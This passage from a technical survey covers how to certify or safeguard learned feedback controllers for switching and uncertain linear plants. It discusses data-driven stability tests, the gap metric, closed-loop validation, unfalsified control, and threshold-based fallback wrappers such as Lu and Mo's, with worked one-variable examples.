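For the unknown plant, the algorithm keeps a region of plausible values of A and B for each mode, and computes both the gain and the wait from that region. It adds small random movements to the commands so that the region keeps shrinking. Until it has enough data on a mode, it uses a fallback gain known to stabilise that mode. With probability at least 1 - 6δ, where the designer chooses δ, the learned waits meet the requirement on the state. That requirement applies to an average, not to each run. The guarantee also assumes that the initial estimate of each mode is close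 to the truth.

Chekan and colleagues measure regret against a controller that knows every mode, uses the optimal gain in each and follows the same formula for waiting. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound grows as

|M|^(1/4) n^(3/4) + m

where |M| is the number of modes and n the number of switches. The number m counts "malignant" switches, after which the best achievable future cost is higher from at least one state. Errors in the estimated waits contribute to the regret, because every extra step in a mode has a cost.

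The bound doesn't show that the average extra cost per switch goes to zero. Chekan and colleagues describe its dependence on the total number of switches, n, as sublinear, which is true of the first term, but m usually grows in proportion to n. If the modes all have different optimal costs, the optimal cost can't keep falling as the plant moves among them, so at least one in every |M| switches is malignant.

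### Controllers with internal state

Some controllers need neither a restricted set of gains nor a wait. Hespanha and Morse (2002), in *Switching between stabilizing controllers*, prove that any finite set of linear controllers that each stabilise a known linear plant can be programmed so that every switching sequence is stable. This changes only the controllers' internal variables, such as a running sum of past errors, and each controller still responds to its input exactly as before when it runs alone from rest.

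The method is easiest to follow for a plant that is stable by itself. The controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, sends both the same commands, and subtracts the model's output from the measured output. If the model is exact, this difference depends only on disturbances and any initial mismatch between the model and the plant. A stable filter then turns the difference into the next command. Every stabilising controller can take this form with a suitable filter, so switching controllers only means switching filters. Because the commands don't affect the filter's input, there is no feedback loop for the switching to destabilise.

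Switching among the filters must still be safe, but their internal states exist only in software, so engineers can choose how to store them. Each stable filter has a Lyapunov function z'Pz, where z is its internal state. If P is written as Ω'Ω and the software stores Ωz instead of z, this function becomes the squared length of the stored vector, so all the filters decrease the same function. Alternatively, the software can reset the internal state to zero at every switch. If the plant is unstable, the construction first adds a fixed controller to stabilise it.

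A static gain u = Kx has no such freedom because it has no internal state, so K completely determines the closed-loop matrix A + BK. A change of coordinates applies to every gain at once, and software cannot reset a plant state such as an aircraft's altitude. Pour Safaei, Hespanha and Stewart, in *Quadratic Optimization for Controller Initialization in MIMO Switching Systems*, note that designers seldom use the two choices that internal state provides: how to represent the controller, and what internal state to give it when it takes over.

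A wrapper could supply the missing state itself. Switching freely between the fast gain for the two-variable plant and its fallback of no control is unsafe when both are static gains, but with the model and filter, switching in any order is safe. The difference between plant and model decays on its own, and so do the commands. However, the command just after a switch no longer equals Kx, and the filter takes time to settle.

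Blanchini and colleagues give an extreme example, in which the added controller affects the plant only around switches. Their plant behaves like a lightly damped spring that can be soft or stiff. Each setting is stable, but if the spring is soft whenever the mass moves outwards and stiff whenever it moves back, the swings grow. They design a controller whose response to its input is zero in either setting once its internal state has settled. It still keeps the plant stable under every switching sequence, because its internal state acts on the plant after each switch. They assume the controller knows immediately which setting is active.

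Hespanha and Morse apply their method to an aircraft's roll angle, using a slow controller that rejects measurement noise well and a fast one that is sensitive to it. Any switching sequence is stable, so a simple rule can choose between them based on the noise level. The guarantee holds for small errors in the plant model, but larger ones let the commands affect the difference between plant and model, which brings back the feedback loop that the method removed.

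## Testing a gain before use when the plant is uncertain

Most of the checks in the last section start from known matrices A and B. Suppose instead that engineers know the one-variable plant only as

x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k)

with a between 1.1 and 1.3 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. A gain K is safe for every plant in this range if a + bK always lies between -1 and 1. If a = 1.3 and b = 0.8, the state grows fastest and commands have the least effect, so K must be below -0.375. If a = 1.1 and b = 1.2, overcorrection is the danger, so K must be above -1.75. The safe gains therefore run from -1.75 to -0.375, compared with -2.2 to -0.2 when a = 1.2 and b = 1.

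A monitor that ignored the uncertainty and used a = 1.2 and b = 1 would accept a gain of -2. If the real plant had a = 1.1 and b = 1.2, the state would change sign and grow in magnitude by 30 per cent at every step.

If the uncertainty is large enough, no single gain, including the fallback's, is safe for every possible plant. For example, if b could be anywhere between 0.25 and 1.75, the weakest plant would need K below -1.2 and the strongest would need K above -1.2. This happens even though each plant in the range has stabilising gains.

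Testing two extreme plants is enough here because a + bK is linear in a and b. When a and b are matrices, as an earlier section explained, testing only the extremes can miss an unstable plant, and the general problem is NP-hard.

The same interval can cover a neural network, which has no K to test. Suppose the network outputs zero at x = 0 and its slope stays between -1.7 and -0.4. Its command then equals some gain in that range times the state, so the state shrinks by at least 2 per cent at every step. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to many variables. They compute limits on how strongly each output of the network may respond to each input, and prove that the closed loop's response to exploration noise of finite total energy stays bounded while the network learns within those limits. During training, they scale the network's weights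 down if its overall slope exceeds the certified limit. The plant's linear part must be stable by itself, so an unstable plant would first need a fixed stabilising controller.

### Letting recorded data define the range

Engineers rarely know the limits on a and b in advance, but they can derive them from a record of states and commands if they know a limit on the noise. van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, assume that the plant obeys

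x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

where w is unknown noise whose total energy over the record is below a known bound. Many pairs of matrices A and B may fit the record. Since any of them could be the real plant, a gain is certain to be safe only if it stabilises them all.

Two short experiments on the one-variable plant show how this works. From x = 1 with no command, the next state is 1.2. From x = 0 with a command of 1, the next state is 1. The noise was therefore 1.2 - a in the first experiment and 1 - b in the second. If the squares of these two numbers add up to at most 0.04, the plants consistent with the data satisfy

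(a - 1.2)² + (b - 1)² ≤ 0.04

which is a disc of radius 0.2. The gains that stabilise every plant in the disc run from about -1.79 to -0.42.

A monitor cannot test every plant in the disc one by one. For a proposed gain of -1.2, define

f = 1 - (a - 1.2b)²
g = 0.04 - (a - 1.2)² - (b - 1)²

The gain stabilises the plant exactly when f is positive, and the plant is consistent with the data exactly when g is at least zero. The monitor must check whether f is positive wherever g is at least zero. For all values of a and b, f - 2.5g is at least 0.9, so f is at least 0.9 wherever g is at least zero. We can therefore use this one inequality to prove the gain safe for all of the infinitely many plants consistent with the data.

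The S-lemma, a classical theorem that Yakubovich first proved, states that such a multiplier exists whenever one quadratic inequality implies another, provided that g is positive somewhere. Van Waarde and colleagues prove a version for matrices. Let Z be the matrix formed by stacking the identity, A' and B'. They construct a matrix N from the record and the noise bound, and a matrix M from P and K, such that

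- Z'NZ ≥ 0 exactly when A and B are consistent with the data
- Z'MZ = P - (A + BK)P(A + BK)'

The gain passes if there are a positive definite P, a number α of at least zero and a number β above zero such that

M - αN - βE ≥ 0

where E has an identity matrix in its top-left block and zeros elsewhere. For a given K, the unknowns P, α and β all enter linearly, so a standard solver can find them. With n state variables and m commands, the matrices have 2n + m rows however long the record is. If the engineers want to find K as well, replacing the product KP with a new unknown L makes that problem linear too.

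Van Waarde and colleagues call their method non-conservative because it finds one gain and one P that work for every consistent plant whenever such a pair exists. This guarantee requires a counterpart of the condition that g is positive somewhere, and engineers can check that counterpart from N.

The test is still somewhat conservative. It rejects a gain that stabilises every consistent plant if different plants need a different P. This cannot happen with one state variable, because V = x² always works. The noise bound can also include plants that the data exclude. If the engineers know that the noise in each of the two experiments is at most 0.14, the consistent plants form a square of half-width 0.14. Replacing this with a limit on the sum of squares gives the larger disc.

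The test also needs persistent excitation. If the controller held a gain of -0.7 throughout, a and b could both be arbitrarily large and still fit the data, so only that gain could pass.

If a learner changes its gain repeatedly, the monitor can combine this method with the earlier fixed-P test by fixing P in advance and solving only for α and β. Every accepted gain then decreases the same V for every consistent plant, so the learner can switch among these gains safely. Requiring V to fall at a set rate r changes only one block of M.

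The proof assumes that the noise bound is correct and that the plant is linear, unchanging and fully measured. Data can show that the bound is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. If commands take effect one step late, a model without a delay may still fit a short record within the noise bound, and the test can then approve a gain that destabilises the real plant.

### Staying close to a controller that works

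Another approach uses the fact that the present controller already stabilises the plant. If a new controller is close enough to it, the new one must be safe too. Vinnicombe's gap metric makes "close enough" precise. For two fixed gains with the same sign on a plant with one measurement and one command, the distance is

|K₁ - K₀| / (√(1 + K₀²) √(1 + K₁²))

This distance never exceeds 1, and it is tiny between gains of 100 and 200 because both are already very strong. For controllers with internal dynamics, the distance is the largest value over all frequencies, with an added condition that rules out misleading comparisons.

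The stability margin is on the same scale as the distance between the present and new controllers. To find the margin, engineers add oscillations of every frequency to the measurement and the command, then divide 1 by the largest factor by which the present loop amplifies them. If the distance is less than the margin, the new controller stabilises the plant. Engineers can calculate the distance without knowing the plant, and they can measure the margin on the loop that is already running.

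With a = 1.2, b = 1 and a working gain of -0.7, the largest amplification is about 2.49, so the margin is 0.40. The test accepts gains from -1.64 to -0.2. The upper limit is exact, but the lower one is conservative, because gains down to -2.2 are stabilising. The amplification is largest for constant signals, where the danger is a gain that is too weak. The test measures distance but not direction, so it restricts stronger gains by the same distance.

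A learner can get around this by moving in stages. From a gain of -1.6, the margin is only 0.13, but gains from -2.2 to -1.21 now pass the test. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, propose limiting controller changes with this metric to avoid temporary instability and very large signals while an adaptive controller is still learning. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, explains that large changes are risky because a plant model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. The model can predict the present loop well and still be badly wrong about the loop a very different controller would create.

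Small steps still cannot take a learner from one stable interval to a separate one. The margin also has to be estimated from noisy measurements. *On Validating Closed-Loop Behaviour from Noisy Frequency-Response Measurements* uses the same metric to bound, at each frequency, how far the actual closed loop may differ from a model's prediction.

### Testing the new controller without inserting it

Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues (2009), in *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data*, keep the directional information the gap metric discards. They leave the working controller in place, add a test signal r to its loop, and record the plant's inputs and outputs. From this record they calculate the signal that would have to be added to the new controller's command to reproduce the recorded plant input.

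For the one-variable plant, the working controller sends u = K₀x + r, and the calculated signal is

z = u - K₁x

where K₁ is the proposed gain. Neither z nor K₁ affects the plant, so the experiment is as safe as the present loop. Let T be the transfer function from r to z, which describes how the loop changes the size and timing of each frequency. With s as the frequency variable, a = 1.2 and b = 1,

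T(s) = (s - 1.2 - K₁) / (s - 1.2 - K₀)

The denominator of T is zero at the eigenvalue of the present loop, and the numerator is zero at the eigenvalue of the proposed one. T therefore shows whether the proposed loop would be stable, even when a and b are unknown.

The simplest test holds r constant and waits for the loop to settle. With K₀ = -0.7 and r = 1, the state settles at 2 and the command at -0.4. For a proposed gain of -0.1, z settles at -0.2, and the negative value rules the gain out, correctly in this case, because the gain is too weak. For a proposed gain of -2.5, z settles at 4.6, so the gain passes even though it overcorrects and destabilises the loop. A positive z is therefore not enough to show that a gain is stabilising.

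The full test also measures how T shifts the phase of oscillations. Dehghani and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, the new controller stabilises the plant exactly when T is nonzero at every frequency and its phase is the same at zero and infinite frequency. Full turns count towards the phase, which does not reset at 360 degrees. In discrete time, the highest-frequency signal alternates at every step. The test rejects the gain of -2.5 because the phase falls by 180 degrees between constant and alternating signals.

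Because the real plant produces the data, the test also captures effects missing from the engineers' model. Suppose commands take effect one step late and the learner proposes a gain of -1.2, which would be ideal without the delay. The constant-signal test still gives a positive value, but the phase of T falls by 360 degrees, so the monitor can reject the gain without any information about the delay.

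Measuring every frequency would take too long, but engineers can stop at a finite one. For typical physical plants, T approaches 1 at high frequencies, and its phase can make no further full turns once |T − 1| stays below 1. The smaller the change of controller, the lower the frequency at which this happens. Engineers can use a rough estimate of the present loop's bandwidth to decide where to stop, but an estimate that is too low would make the result unreliable.

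In *Checking if controllers are stabilizing using closed-loop data*, Lanzon, Lecchini and colleagues (2006) tried an earlier version in simulation. On a plant with two commands, they ran one constant-signal experiment for each command and put the settled outputs in a matrix. A stabilising controller would give a positive determinant. The determinant was -0.77, so they rejected the controller, which would have produced three unstable eigenvalues. On a plant with one command, the settled output was 4.74, which was inconclusive. They then needed measurements only up to 1.27 radians per second, where the phase was -51.4 degrees. The test rounds this to the nearest multiple of 180 degrees, which is zero, so they correctly accepted the controller.

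Rounding makes the test tolerant of noise. A phase error of up to 38 degrees at that last frequency would not have changed the result. In the 2009 paper, Dehghani and colleagues judge that errors of about 30 degrees in phase and 3 decibels (about 40 per cent) in magnitude would not have changed the conclusion for their one-command example. The tolerance is smaller if the proposed gain is close to a stability limit, because T then comes close to zero and its phase changes abruptly.

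These proofs require a linear plant that doesn't change and a working controller that already stabilises it. They assume the new controller stays in use, so a learner that switches repeatedly still needs a shared Lyapunov function or a waiting time between switches. *Data-driven controller validation* proposes another test of this kind, which guarantees stability only for infinitely long records. With finite noisy data, the test can only estimate its stability condition, so engineers must choose between more reliability and fewer needless rejections.

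### Accepting a controller until the data contradict it

All of these tests reject a controller unless they can show that it is safe. Safonov and Tsao's unfalsified control instead starts with a set of candidate controllers and a performance claim, and discards a candidate only when the data contradict that claim. According to *Controller validation* (Brozenec, Tsao and Safonov, 2001), engineers can test a candidate this way with data recorded while another controller was in the loop.

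Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, describe a common version. Let y be the plant's output, and suppose each candidate multiplies the error r - y by a number C to get the command u, where r is the target the output should follow. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates the target that would have produced exactly the recorded signals if that candidate had been in control:

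r̃ = u/C + y

It then gives the candidate the cost

V = max (‖u‖² + ‖r̃ - y‖²) / (‖r̃‖² + c)

where ‖u‖² is the total of u² up to a given time, the maximum is over all times so far, and c is a positive constant. The algorithm switches to the candidate with the lowest cost if the present controller's cost exceeds it by more than a small amount.

Dehghani and colleagues tested this in simulation on the plant dy/dt = y + u, with candidate controllers C = 2 and C = 0.5. The first stabilises the plant. With the second, the closed loop is dy/dt = 0.5y + 0.5r, where r is the target, so any deviation grows by about 65 per cent a second. They started with the stabilising controller and a target of sin t, and the algorithm switched to the destabilising one.

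The mistake comes from the cost formula. While C = 2 is in control and after the initial transient has faded, the ratio inside the maximum approaches 5 for C = 2 but only 2 for C = 0.5. The calculated target for C = 0.5 is a larger wave, so the recorded error and command are small relative to it. If the plant had started in the same state and followed that target exactly, C = 0.5 would have produced the recorded signals. An unstable loop can follow a bounded path if nothing disturbs it. The record contains no growing deviation because C = 2 was suppressing any that arose.

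The algorithm corrected itself only after using the bad controller, C = 0.5. With a minimum of five seconds between switches, C = 0.5 stayed in control for five seconds. With a minimum of one second, it was in control for seven seconds in total because the algorithm went back to it. With a minimum of 0.1 seconds, the total fell to 2.5 seconds, but the algorithm switched six times. When the minimum was five seconds and the plant started at 10 instead of zero, C = 0.5 stayed in control for 20 seconds and the command exceeded 7,400.

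Wang, Paul and colleagues nevertheless claim, in *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, that such switching can never induce instability if at least one candidate can stabilise the plant. This claim is compatible with the simulation because the stability proof concerns the long run. Under the proof's conditions, the algorithm switches finitely many times and ends with a controller whose stability the data do not contradict, but it can try destabilising controllers before then.

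Besides a stabilising candidate, the proof that Dehghani and colleagues review requires a cost function that never decreases over time and stays bounded exactly when the data are consistent with stability. The candidates must also be linear and have stable inverses so that the algorithm can calculate their targets. Dehghani and colleagues accept that the number of switches to a bad controller is limited if the candidate set is finite, the time between switches is fixed and the starting state lies within known bounds. But the possible time under bad control grows with the range of starting states, and no single limit covers every starting state.

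An aircraft or a reactor could exceed its physical limits long before the algorithm settles, and the long-run proof alone doesn't rule this out. Unfalsified control could still serve as the untrusted controller in a wrapper whose monitor checks the state and switches to a fallback before the plant exceeds a limit.

### Screening random gains for a soft robot

*Control-Oriented Learning for Dynamic Tracking and Stability Analysis of Soft Pneumatic Actuators* (Kumar and Barth, August 2026) reports a hardware test of predictions from a learned model. The hardware was a flexible arm made of three 3D-printed bellows. Air pressure stretches and bends the arm, and the aim is to move its tip along a chosen path. The material's flexibility and the delays in the air supply make it hard to derive an accurate model from physics.

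Kumar and Barth recorded 500 seconds of motion while changing the pressures in steps. They fitted a quadratic formula for where the tip comes to rest at each pressure and a linear model for how it moves around that position. The controller responds to the present error through a gain matrix K_P and to the accumulated error through K_I. They combine the controller with the linear model to get a closed-loop matrix for 12 state variables, then apply the usual eigenvalue test to that matrix.

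They then changed all the entries of both gain matrices at random, calculated the largest eigenvalue magnitude and ran the controllers on the real arm, including those they predicted to be unstable. The tip had to follow a circle once every ten seconds. They show three kinds of result:

| Typical size of K_P | Typical size of K_I | Largest predicted magnitude | Behaviour of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
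| 2 | 10 | Below 1 | Followed the circle |
| 5 | 5 | Close to 1 | Oscillated |
| 10 | 1 | Above 1 | Diverged rapidly |

Kumar and Barth stopped the diverging run early to avoid damaging the arm. Running gains that had failed the check was useful because it tested whether the rejections were justified.

They conclude that the model "reliably predicts" local behaviour, but they show only representative runs and do not report how many gains they tried. To judge a monitor, engineers need to know how often an accepted gain diverges on the hardware. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens less than once in 100 times, they would need about 300 independent trials of accepted gains without a failure. That result would apply only to gains drawn from the same distribution. A learner that searches for the best gain in the model may favour gains whose performance the model overestimates.

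The eigenvalue calculation proves only that the fitted linear model is stable with that gain near one operating point. It tests the gain on a single estimate of the plant, not on the range of plants consistent with the data, like the monitor that accepts a gain of -2 because it treats a = 1.2 and b = 1 as exact. Kumar and Barth warn that the prediction may fail after a large change of operating point or as the material ages. All their training data came from free motion, so the model does not explicitly account for an arm carrying a load or touching something.

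## Running an unverified gain under a limit on its disagreement with the fallback

The tests so far check a gain before it runs, which requires a plant model, a data record or a test signal. Lu and Mo's October 2022 wrapper runs the learned gain K₁ without ever testing whether it is stabilising, and limits only how far K₁'s command may differ from the command the fallback gain K₀ would send.

At each step the monitor computes |(K₁ - K₀)x|, the size of the difference between the learned and fallback control inputs. While this stays below a threshold M, the plant receives the learned input K₁x. Once it reaches M, the fallback takes over for t steps, and then the monitor tries the learned gain again.

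The monitor needs only the two gains and the measured state, not A or B, which engineers usually don't know when they turn to a learner. They do need a K₀ that they know stabilises the plant. If the plant is stable without control, K₀ can be zero. Otherwise, they can get K₀ from an adaptive method designed only to find a stabilising gain.

### Why the average cost stays finite

Whichever gain is in use, the command equals K₀x plus a difference smaller than M, and the difference is zero while the fallback is in control. The plant therefore obeys

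x(k+1) = (A + BK₀)x(k) + d(k) + w(k)

where w is noise and d is B times the difference. The length of d is at most M‖B‖, where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can lengthen a command. This is the fallback's own closed loop with one extra disturbance, and K₁ appears only inside that disturbance.

Lu and Mo take V = x'P₀x, where P₀ solves

(A + BK₀)'P₀(A + BK₀) - P₀ + Q + K₀'RK₀ = 0

and Q and R are the weights that the cost places on squared states and squared commands. Without disturbances, the fallback reduces V to at most r times its current value at each step, with r below 1. To separate this decrease from the effect of d and w, the proof uses the inequality

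(a + b)² ≤ (1 + σ)a² + (1 + 1/σ)b²

which holds for any positive σ. Lu and Mo choose σ so that the factor multiplying V is halfway between r and 1. If E stands for the average over the noise, this gives

E V(k+1) ≤ ½(1 + r) E V(k) + 2(M²‖B‖²‖P₀‖ + ν)(1 + r)/(1 - r)

where ν is the average value of V after one step of noise from rest. The factor ½(1 + r) is below 1, so if the plant starts at rest, the average of V never exceeds

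4(1 + r)(M²‖B‖²‖P₀‖ + ν)/(1 - r)²

The long-run cost per step is at most twice this, plus 2‖R‖M². Neither K₁ nor t appears in the bound.

Lu and Mo state the theorem for one fixed K₁, but the proof only requires each command to differ from the fallback's by at most M, so it also covers a gain that changes at every step or a neural network that has no gain. The proof uses only the average squared size of the noise, so the same bound holds for non-Gaussian noise.

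Lu and Mo's May 2022 wrapper, which checked the size of the state, lacks this protection against a very large gain. If the monitor accepts any state below 1.4 on the one-variable plant, a gain of -100 can send the state from 1 to -98.8 in one step. If the wrapper instead limits the disagreement between the two commands to M = 1, with a fallback gain of -0.7, it switches to the fallback once the state reaches about 0.01, and the last command it accepts from the gain of -100 cannot push the state beyond 1.

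### An unstable gain behind the threshold

Suppose the learner on the one-variable plant proposes K₁ = 0, so it sends no command and the state grows by a fifth at each step. The fallback gain is still -0.7 and M is still 1. The difference between the commands is 0.7 times the state, so the fallback takes over when the state reaches 1.43.

From 0.1, the state climbs to 1.54 in 15 steps and triggers the fallback. If t = 1, the fallback halves the state once, and the learned gain drives it back to the threshold in four steps. The state then keeps cycling and never exceeds 1.72. If t = 10, the fallback shrinks the state to 0.0015, and the learned gain takes 38 steps to bring it back to the threshold. Both runs stay within the limit of 2M derived earlier for any learner on this plant.

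The cost formula is much looser. With Q = R = 1 and noise of variance 1, it gives about 37M² + 35. At M = 0 the fallback alone controls the system and the true cost is 1.99, but the formula gives 35. Engineers can use the formula to show that the cost is finite, but not to predict its value.

### Choosing the threshold

A larger M gives a bad gain more room, and a smaller M interrupts a good gain more often. The one-variable plant shows how unequal these two effects can be. Suppose the learned gain is now -1.2, which cancels the whole deviation in one step, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the cost is just the squared state. The learned gain alone costs 1 per step and the fallback alone costs 1.33. With t = 1, direct calculation gives:

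| M | Extra cost with the good gain | Limit on the average squared state for any learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 8% | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | About 0.8% | 11 |
| 2 | About 0.03% | 18 |

Doubling M from 1 to 2 cuts the loss by a factor of more than 200 and roughly triples the worst case. (The last column assumes that the learner cannot foresee the noise.)

For a general linear plant with Gaussian noise, Lu and Mo prove that the loss with a stabilising K₁ is at most of order

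t^(1/4) exp(-cM²)

as M grows. The constant c is inversely proportional to the square of ‖K₁ - K₀‖, so a learned gain twice as far from the fallback needs twice the threshold for the same exponential factor.

The proof treats each run of t fallback steps as one long step. It requires a shared Lyapunov function that decreases both under one step of K₁ and under t steps of K₀. If K₁ is stabilising, such a function exists for a large enough t, because t steps of the fallback shrink every state towards zero as t grows. Only unusually large noise can then push the state far enough to trigger the fallback, and the probability of that falls like the tail of a Gaussian distribution. Each trigger takes the learned gain out of use for at most t steps. The factor t^(1/4) appears because the proof takes the fourth root of the resulting probability.

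Heavy-tailed noise produces very large shocks more often than Gaussian noise does. If its fourth power still has a finite average, the bound on the loss becomes t^(1/4)/M. Halving this bound requires doubling M, which quadruples the M² term in the cost bound. The bound on the loss may be pessimistic, because in the one-variable example above, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/M² under such noise.

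How long t must be for this efficiency result to hold depends on the plant and on K₁. Engineers don't know the plant and can't know K₁ before the learner proposes it, so they can choose a generous t but can't confirm in advance that it is long enough. The finite cost bound holds even if t is too short.

### Tests on the Tennessee Eastman process

Lu and Mo simulated a simplified linear version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant model that researchers often use to compare controllers. The simplified version has eight state variables and four commands. The plant is stable by itself, so they set K₀ = 0, which means the fallback sends no command.

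The first test used the optimal gain with 0.33 added to every entry, which gave a closed loop whose largest eigenvalue magnitude was about 1.01. The state grew exponentially without the wrapper, but not with the wrapper set to M = 1 and t = 10 under the same noise. The instability was mild, because at 1 per cent growth a step the state takes about 70 steps to double. The proof also covers gains that make the state grow much faster, but this simulation doesn't test them.

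In the second test, the learned gain was optimal, so any extra cost came from unnecessary interruptions. Lu and Mo kept t at 10, raised M from 0.4 to 3.1 and averaged 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps for each value of M. They plotted the loss against M on log-log axes, and the curve fell faster than a straight line.

This shows that the loss fell faster than a fixed power of M over this range, but it doesn't confirm that the loss falls faster than exponentially, as they conclude. A straight line on a log-log plot represents a power of M, such as 1/M², and an ordinary exponential also bends below it. The result is therefore consistent with both exp(-cM²) and exp(-cM). A plot with a logarithmic scale only for the loss would have distinguished them.

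### How long the fallback should stay

The value of t matters even though t does not appear in the cost bound. In the May paper's adaptive example on the two-variable plant, the oscillation mentioned earlier occurred with t = 1, but the state recovered with t = 30.

The plant's transient growth helps explain the difference. With no command, the length of the plant's state can grow by up to 44 per cent in one step before it starts to settle. It takes 13 steps for every undisturbed state to become shorter than it was at the start. After 30 steps, its length is less than 5 per cent of its initial value. A wrapper that returns control to the learner after one step can therefore do so when the state is larger than the one that triggered the fallback.

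*Almost Surely √T Regret Bound for Adaptive LQR* (Lu and Mo, 2023) describes the same problem in an earlier cut-off controller by Wang and Janson, which fell back to a known gain when the state became large but could switch back and forth frequently. According to Lu and Mo, this restricted the controller's proof to pairs of closed-loop matrices that commute. The matrices G and H from the earlier switching example do not commute.

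### A learner that updates at every step

In the 2023 paper, Lu and Mo apply the threshold to a learner that re-estimates A and B by least squares and computes a new gain at every step k. They write out the case of a plant that is stable by itself. This loses no generality, because a plant with a known stabilising gain K₀ can be put in the same form by replacing A with A + BK₀ and defining the learner's command as the difference from K₀x.

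At step k, the fallback takes over if the size of either the learned command or the learned gain exceeds log k, and it stays in control for log k steps, rounded down. At step 1,000 the threshold is 6.9 and the fallback stays for 6 steps. At step 1,000,000 these become 13.8 and 13. The controller also adds random noise to the command to keep the estimates improving, and shrinks this noise in proportion to k^(-1/4).

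The proof divides the system's behavior into three stages. At first the estimates may be poor, and the threshold keeps the state from exploding while data accumulate. Later the learned gains become good enough that the same Lyapunov function works for one step of a learned gain and for a whole run of fallback steps. Finally, the learned commands stay below the rising threshold and the fallback never takes over again. The probability that this last stage has not begun by step T falls faster than any inverse power of T.

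The regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, with probability 1. Several earlier methods reach the same rate only with probability 1 - δ, where the designer fixes δ beforehand. With the remaining probability δ, their gain may not converge to the best one and may even destabilise the system. A safeguard around the gain lets the learner withstand a bad gain and keep learning.

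The rising threshold suits a plant that never changes. For any chosen probability below 1, Lu and Mo give a bound on the size of the state that holds at all times with that probability, but the bound grows in proportion to log k, so it would eventually exceed any physical limit. If the plant changed after a million steps, the learner would have a much looser threshold than at the start and a million old measurements that no longer described the plant. Engineers could avoid the growing bound by keeping M fixed, but occasional interruptions would then continue for as long as the plant runs.

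Chekan and colleagues instead keep the fallback in use until they have enough data on a mode. The amount needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the elapsed time, so the total time on the fallback also grows slowly. Waiting avoids most trials of bad gains on the plant, but it requires a learning method whose errors engineers can bound, while the command threshold works with any learner.

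### What happens when the assumptions fail

The fallback's strength determines how much harm a difference of M can do. If the one-variable plant's growth factor drifts from 1.2 to 1.6, the fallback gain of -0.7 still stabilises it, but each step removes only a tenth of the deviation instead of half. Without noise, the long-run limit on the deviation rises from 2M to 10M. The monitor would not detect this drift directly, because it compares two commands and does not compare the plant with a model.

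Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, study how to choose among several candidate controllers when engineers don't know which one suits the plant and some may destabilise it. Their algorithm runs candidates for a period at a time and scores them from the measured outputs, separating the current candidate's effect from the lingering effects of earlier ones. It identifies the matching controller among N candidates in a number of steps that grows as N log² N, and the plant's total response stays within a fixed multiple of the total disturbance, both measured as sums of squares. The unfalsified control discussed earlier lacked such a finite-time guarantee. But the algorithm still tries destabilising candidates on the plant, and a trusted fallback would cut those trials short.

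Small measurement errors have a limited effect. On the original one-variable plant, an error of up to 0.1 in the measured state changes the fallback's command by up to 0.07, so the long-run limit rises from 2M to 2M + 0.14. A plant is harder to protect when only some of its state variables are measured, because neither gain can be applied directly. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (Lu and Mo, 2022) extends the switching method to this case.

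Actuator limits are more serious when the plant is unstable. Under the earlier actuator limit of 1, no controller can recover the one-variable plant from beyond 5. With M = 3, a learner that pushes in the wrong direction as hard as the threshold allows can take the state from zero past 5 in five steps. Any M below 2.5 prevents this if there is no noise, but under Gaussian noise a rare shock will eventually carry the state past 5 whatever the value of M, and the finite cost bound then no longer holds.

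A plant that is stable by itself is much easier to protect from this problem because its fallback gain K₀ can be zero. The difference from the fallback is then the whole command, so the wrapper never sends a command larger than M. If engineers set M below the actuator limit, the actuator never saturates and the proof applies unchanged. Lu and Mo's Tennessee Eastman tests used K₀ = 0 but did not include an actuator limit.

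The threshold can also slow recovery when every assumption holds. Suppose a shock moves the original one-variable plant, without an actuator limit, to x = 10. The good gain of -1.2 would bring it back to zero in one step, but its command differs from the fallback's by 5. With M = 1 and t = 1, the monitor uses the fallback for three steps before it allows the learned gain to bring the plant to zero. The monitor rejects the learned command when the disagreement is large, even if that command is better, and with a fixed gain the disagreement is largest far from rest. Another option is to blend the two commands according to a trust coefficient.

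### Judging the command by whether V decreases

A monitor with a model of the plant can avoid this drawback by checking how the learned command affects a Lyapunov function V for the fallback. *Global Asymptotic Stability of Nonlinear Systems while Exploiting Properties of Uncertified Feedback*, by Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha, presents such a wrapper for nonlinear plants in continuous time. V must be known, and the monitor uses it with the plant model to calculate how fast V would change under the untrusted controller.

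The fallback hands over control when V would fall at a rate of at least σ₀ under the untrusted controller. At that moment, the monitor stores the value of V in a variable v. While the untrusted controller runs, v changes according to

dv/dt = -σ₁ + μ(V - v)

where μ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The thresholds σ₀ and σ₁ depend on the distance from the target, and σ₀ is always the larger. The fallback returns only when V is falling no faster than σ₁ and has also caught up with v. The untrusted controller can therefore let V rise for a while, as long as V stays below the declining limit v.

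In their proof, Wintz and colleagues use the larger of V and v as a Lyapunov function. While the fallback runs, both decrease. While the untrusted controller runs, v decreases whenever it is at least as large as V. If V is larger, it must be falling fast enough, because otherwise the monitor would already have switched to the fallback. The larger of the two therefore always decreases until the plant reaches its target. The gap between σ₀ and σ₁ ensures a minimum time between switches. This guarantees that the state comes to rest, which Lu and Mo's rule cannot guarantee even without noise.

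One example is a plant with two state variables that tends to spiral away from zero, faster at larger distances. The untrusted controller is optimal for a linear approximation of the plant near zero. Direct calculation shows that it works only within a distance of 0.25 from zero, and the state grows beyond that. The wrapper doesn't need this figure. It uses the stronger fallback far from zero and the untrusted controller close to zero, where the commands can be much smaller.

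In another example, the untrusted controller plans each command to last one second but needs two seconds to compute the next one, so it keeps sending an outdated command. V falls during the first second and then rises. With μ = 1, V climbs almost back to its value at the handover before the fallback takes over. With μ = 26, v follows V down more closely, so the fallback takes over sooner. The state converges in both cases, so engineers can choose μ according to how much temporary deterioration they will accept.

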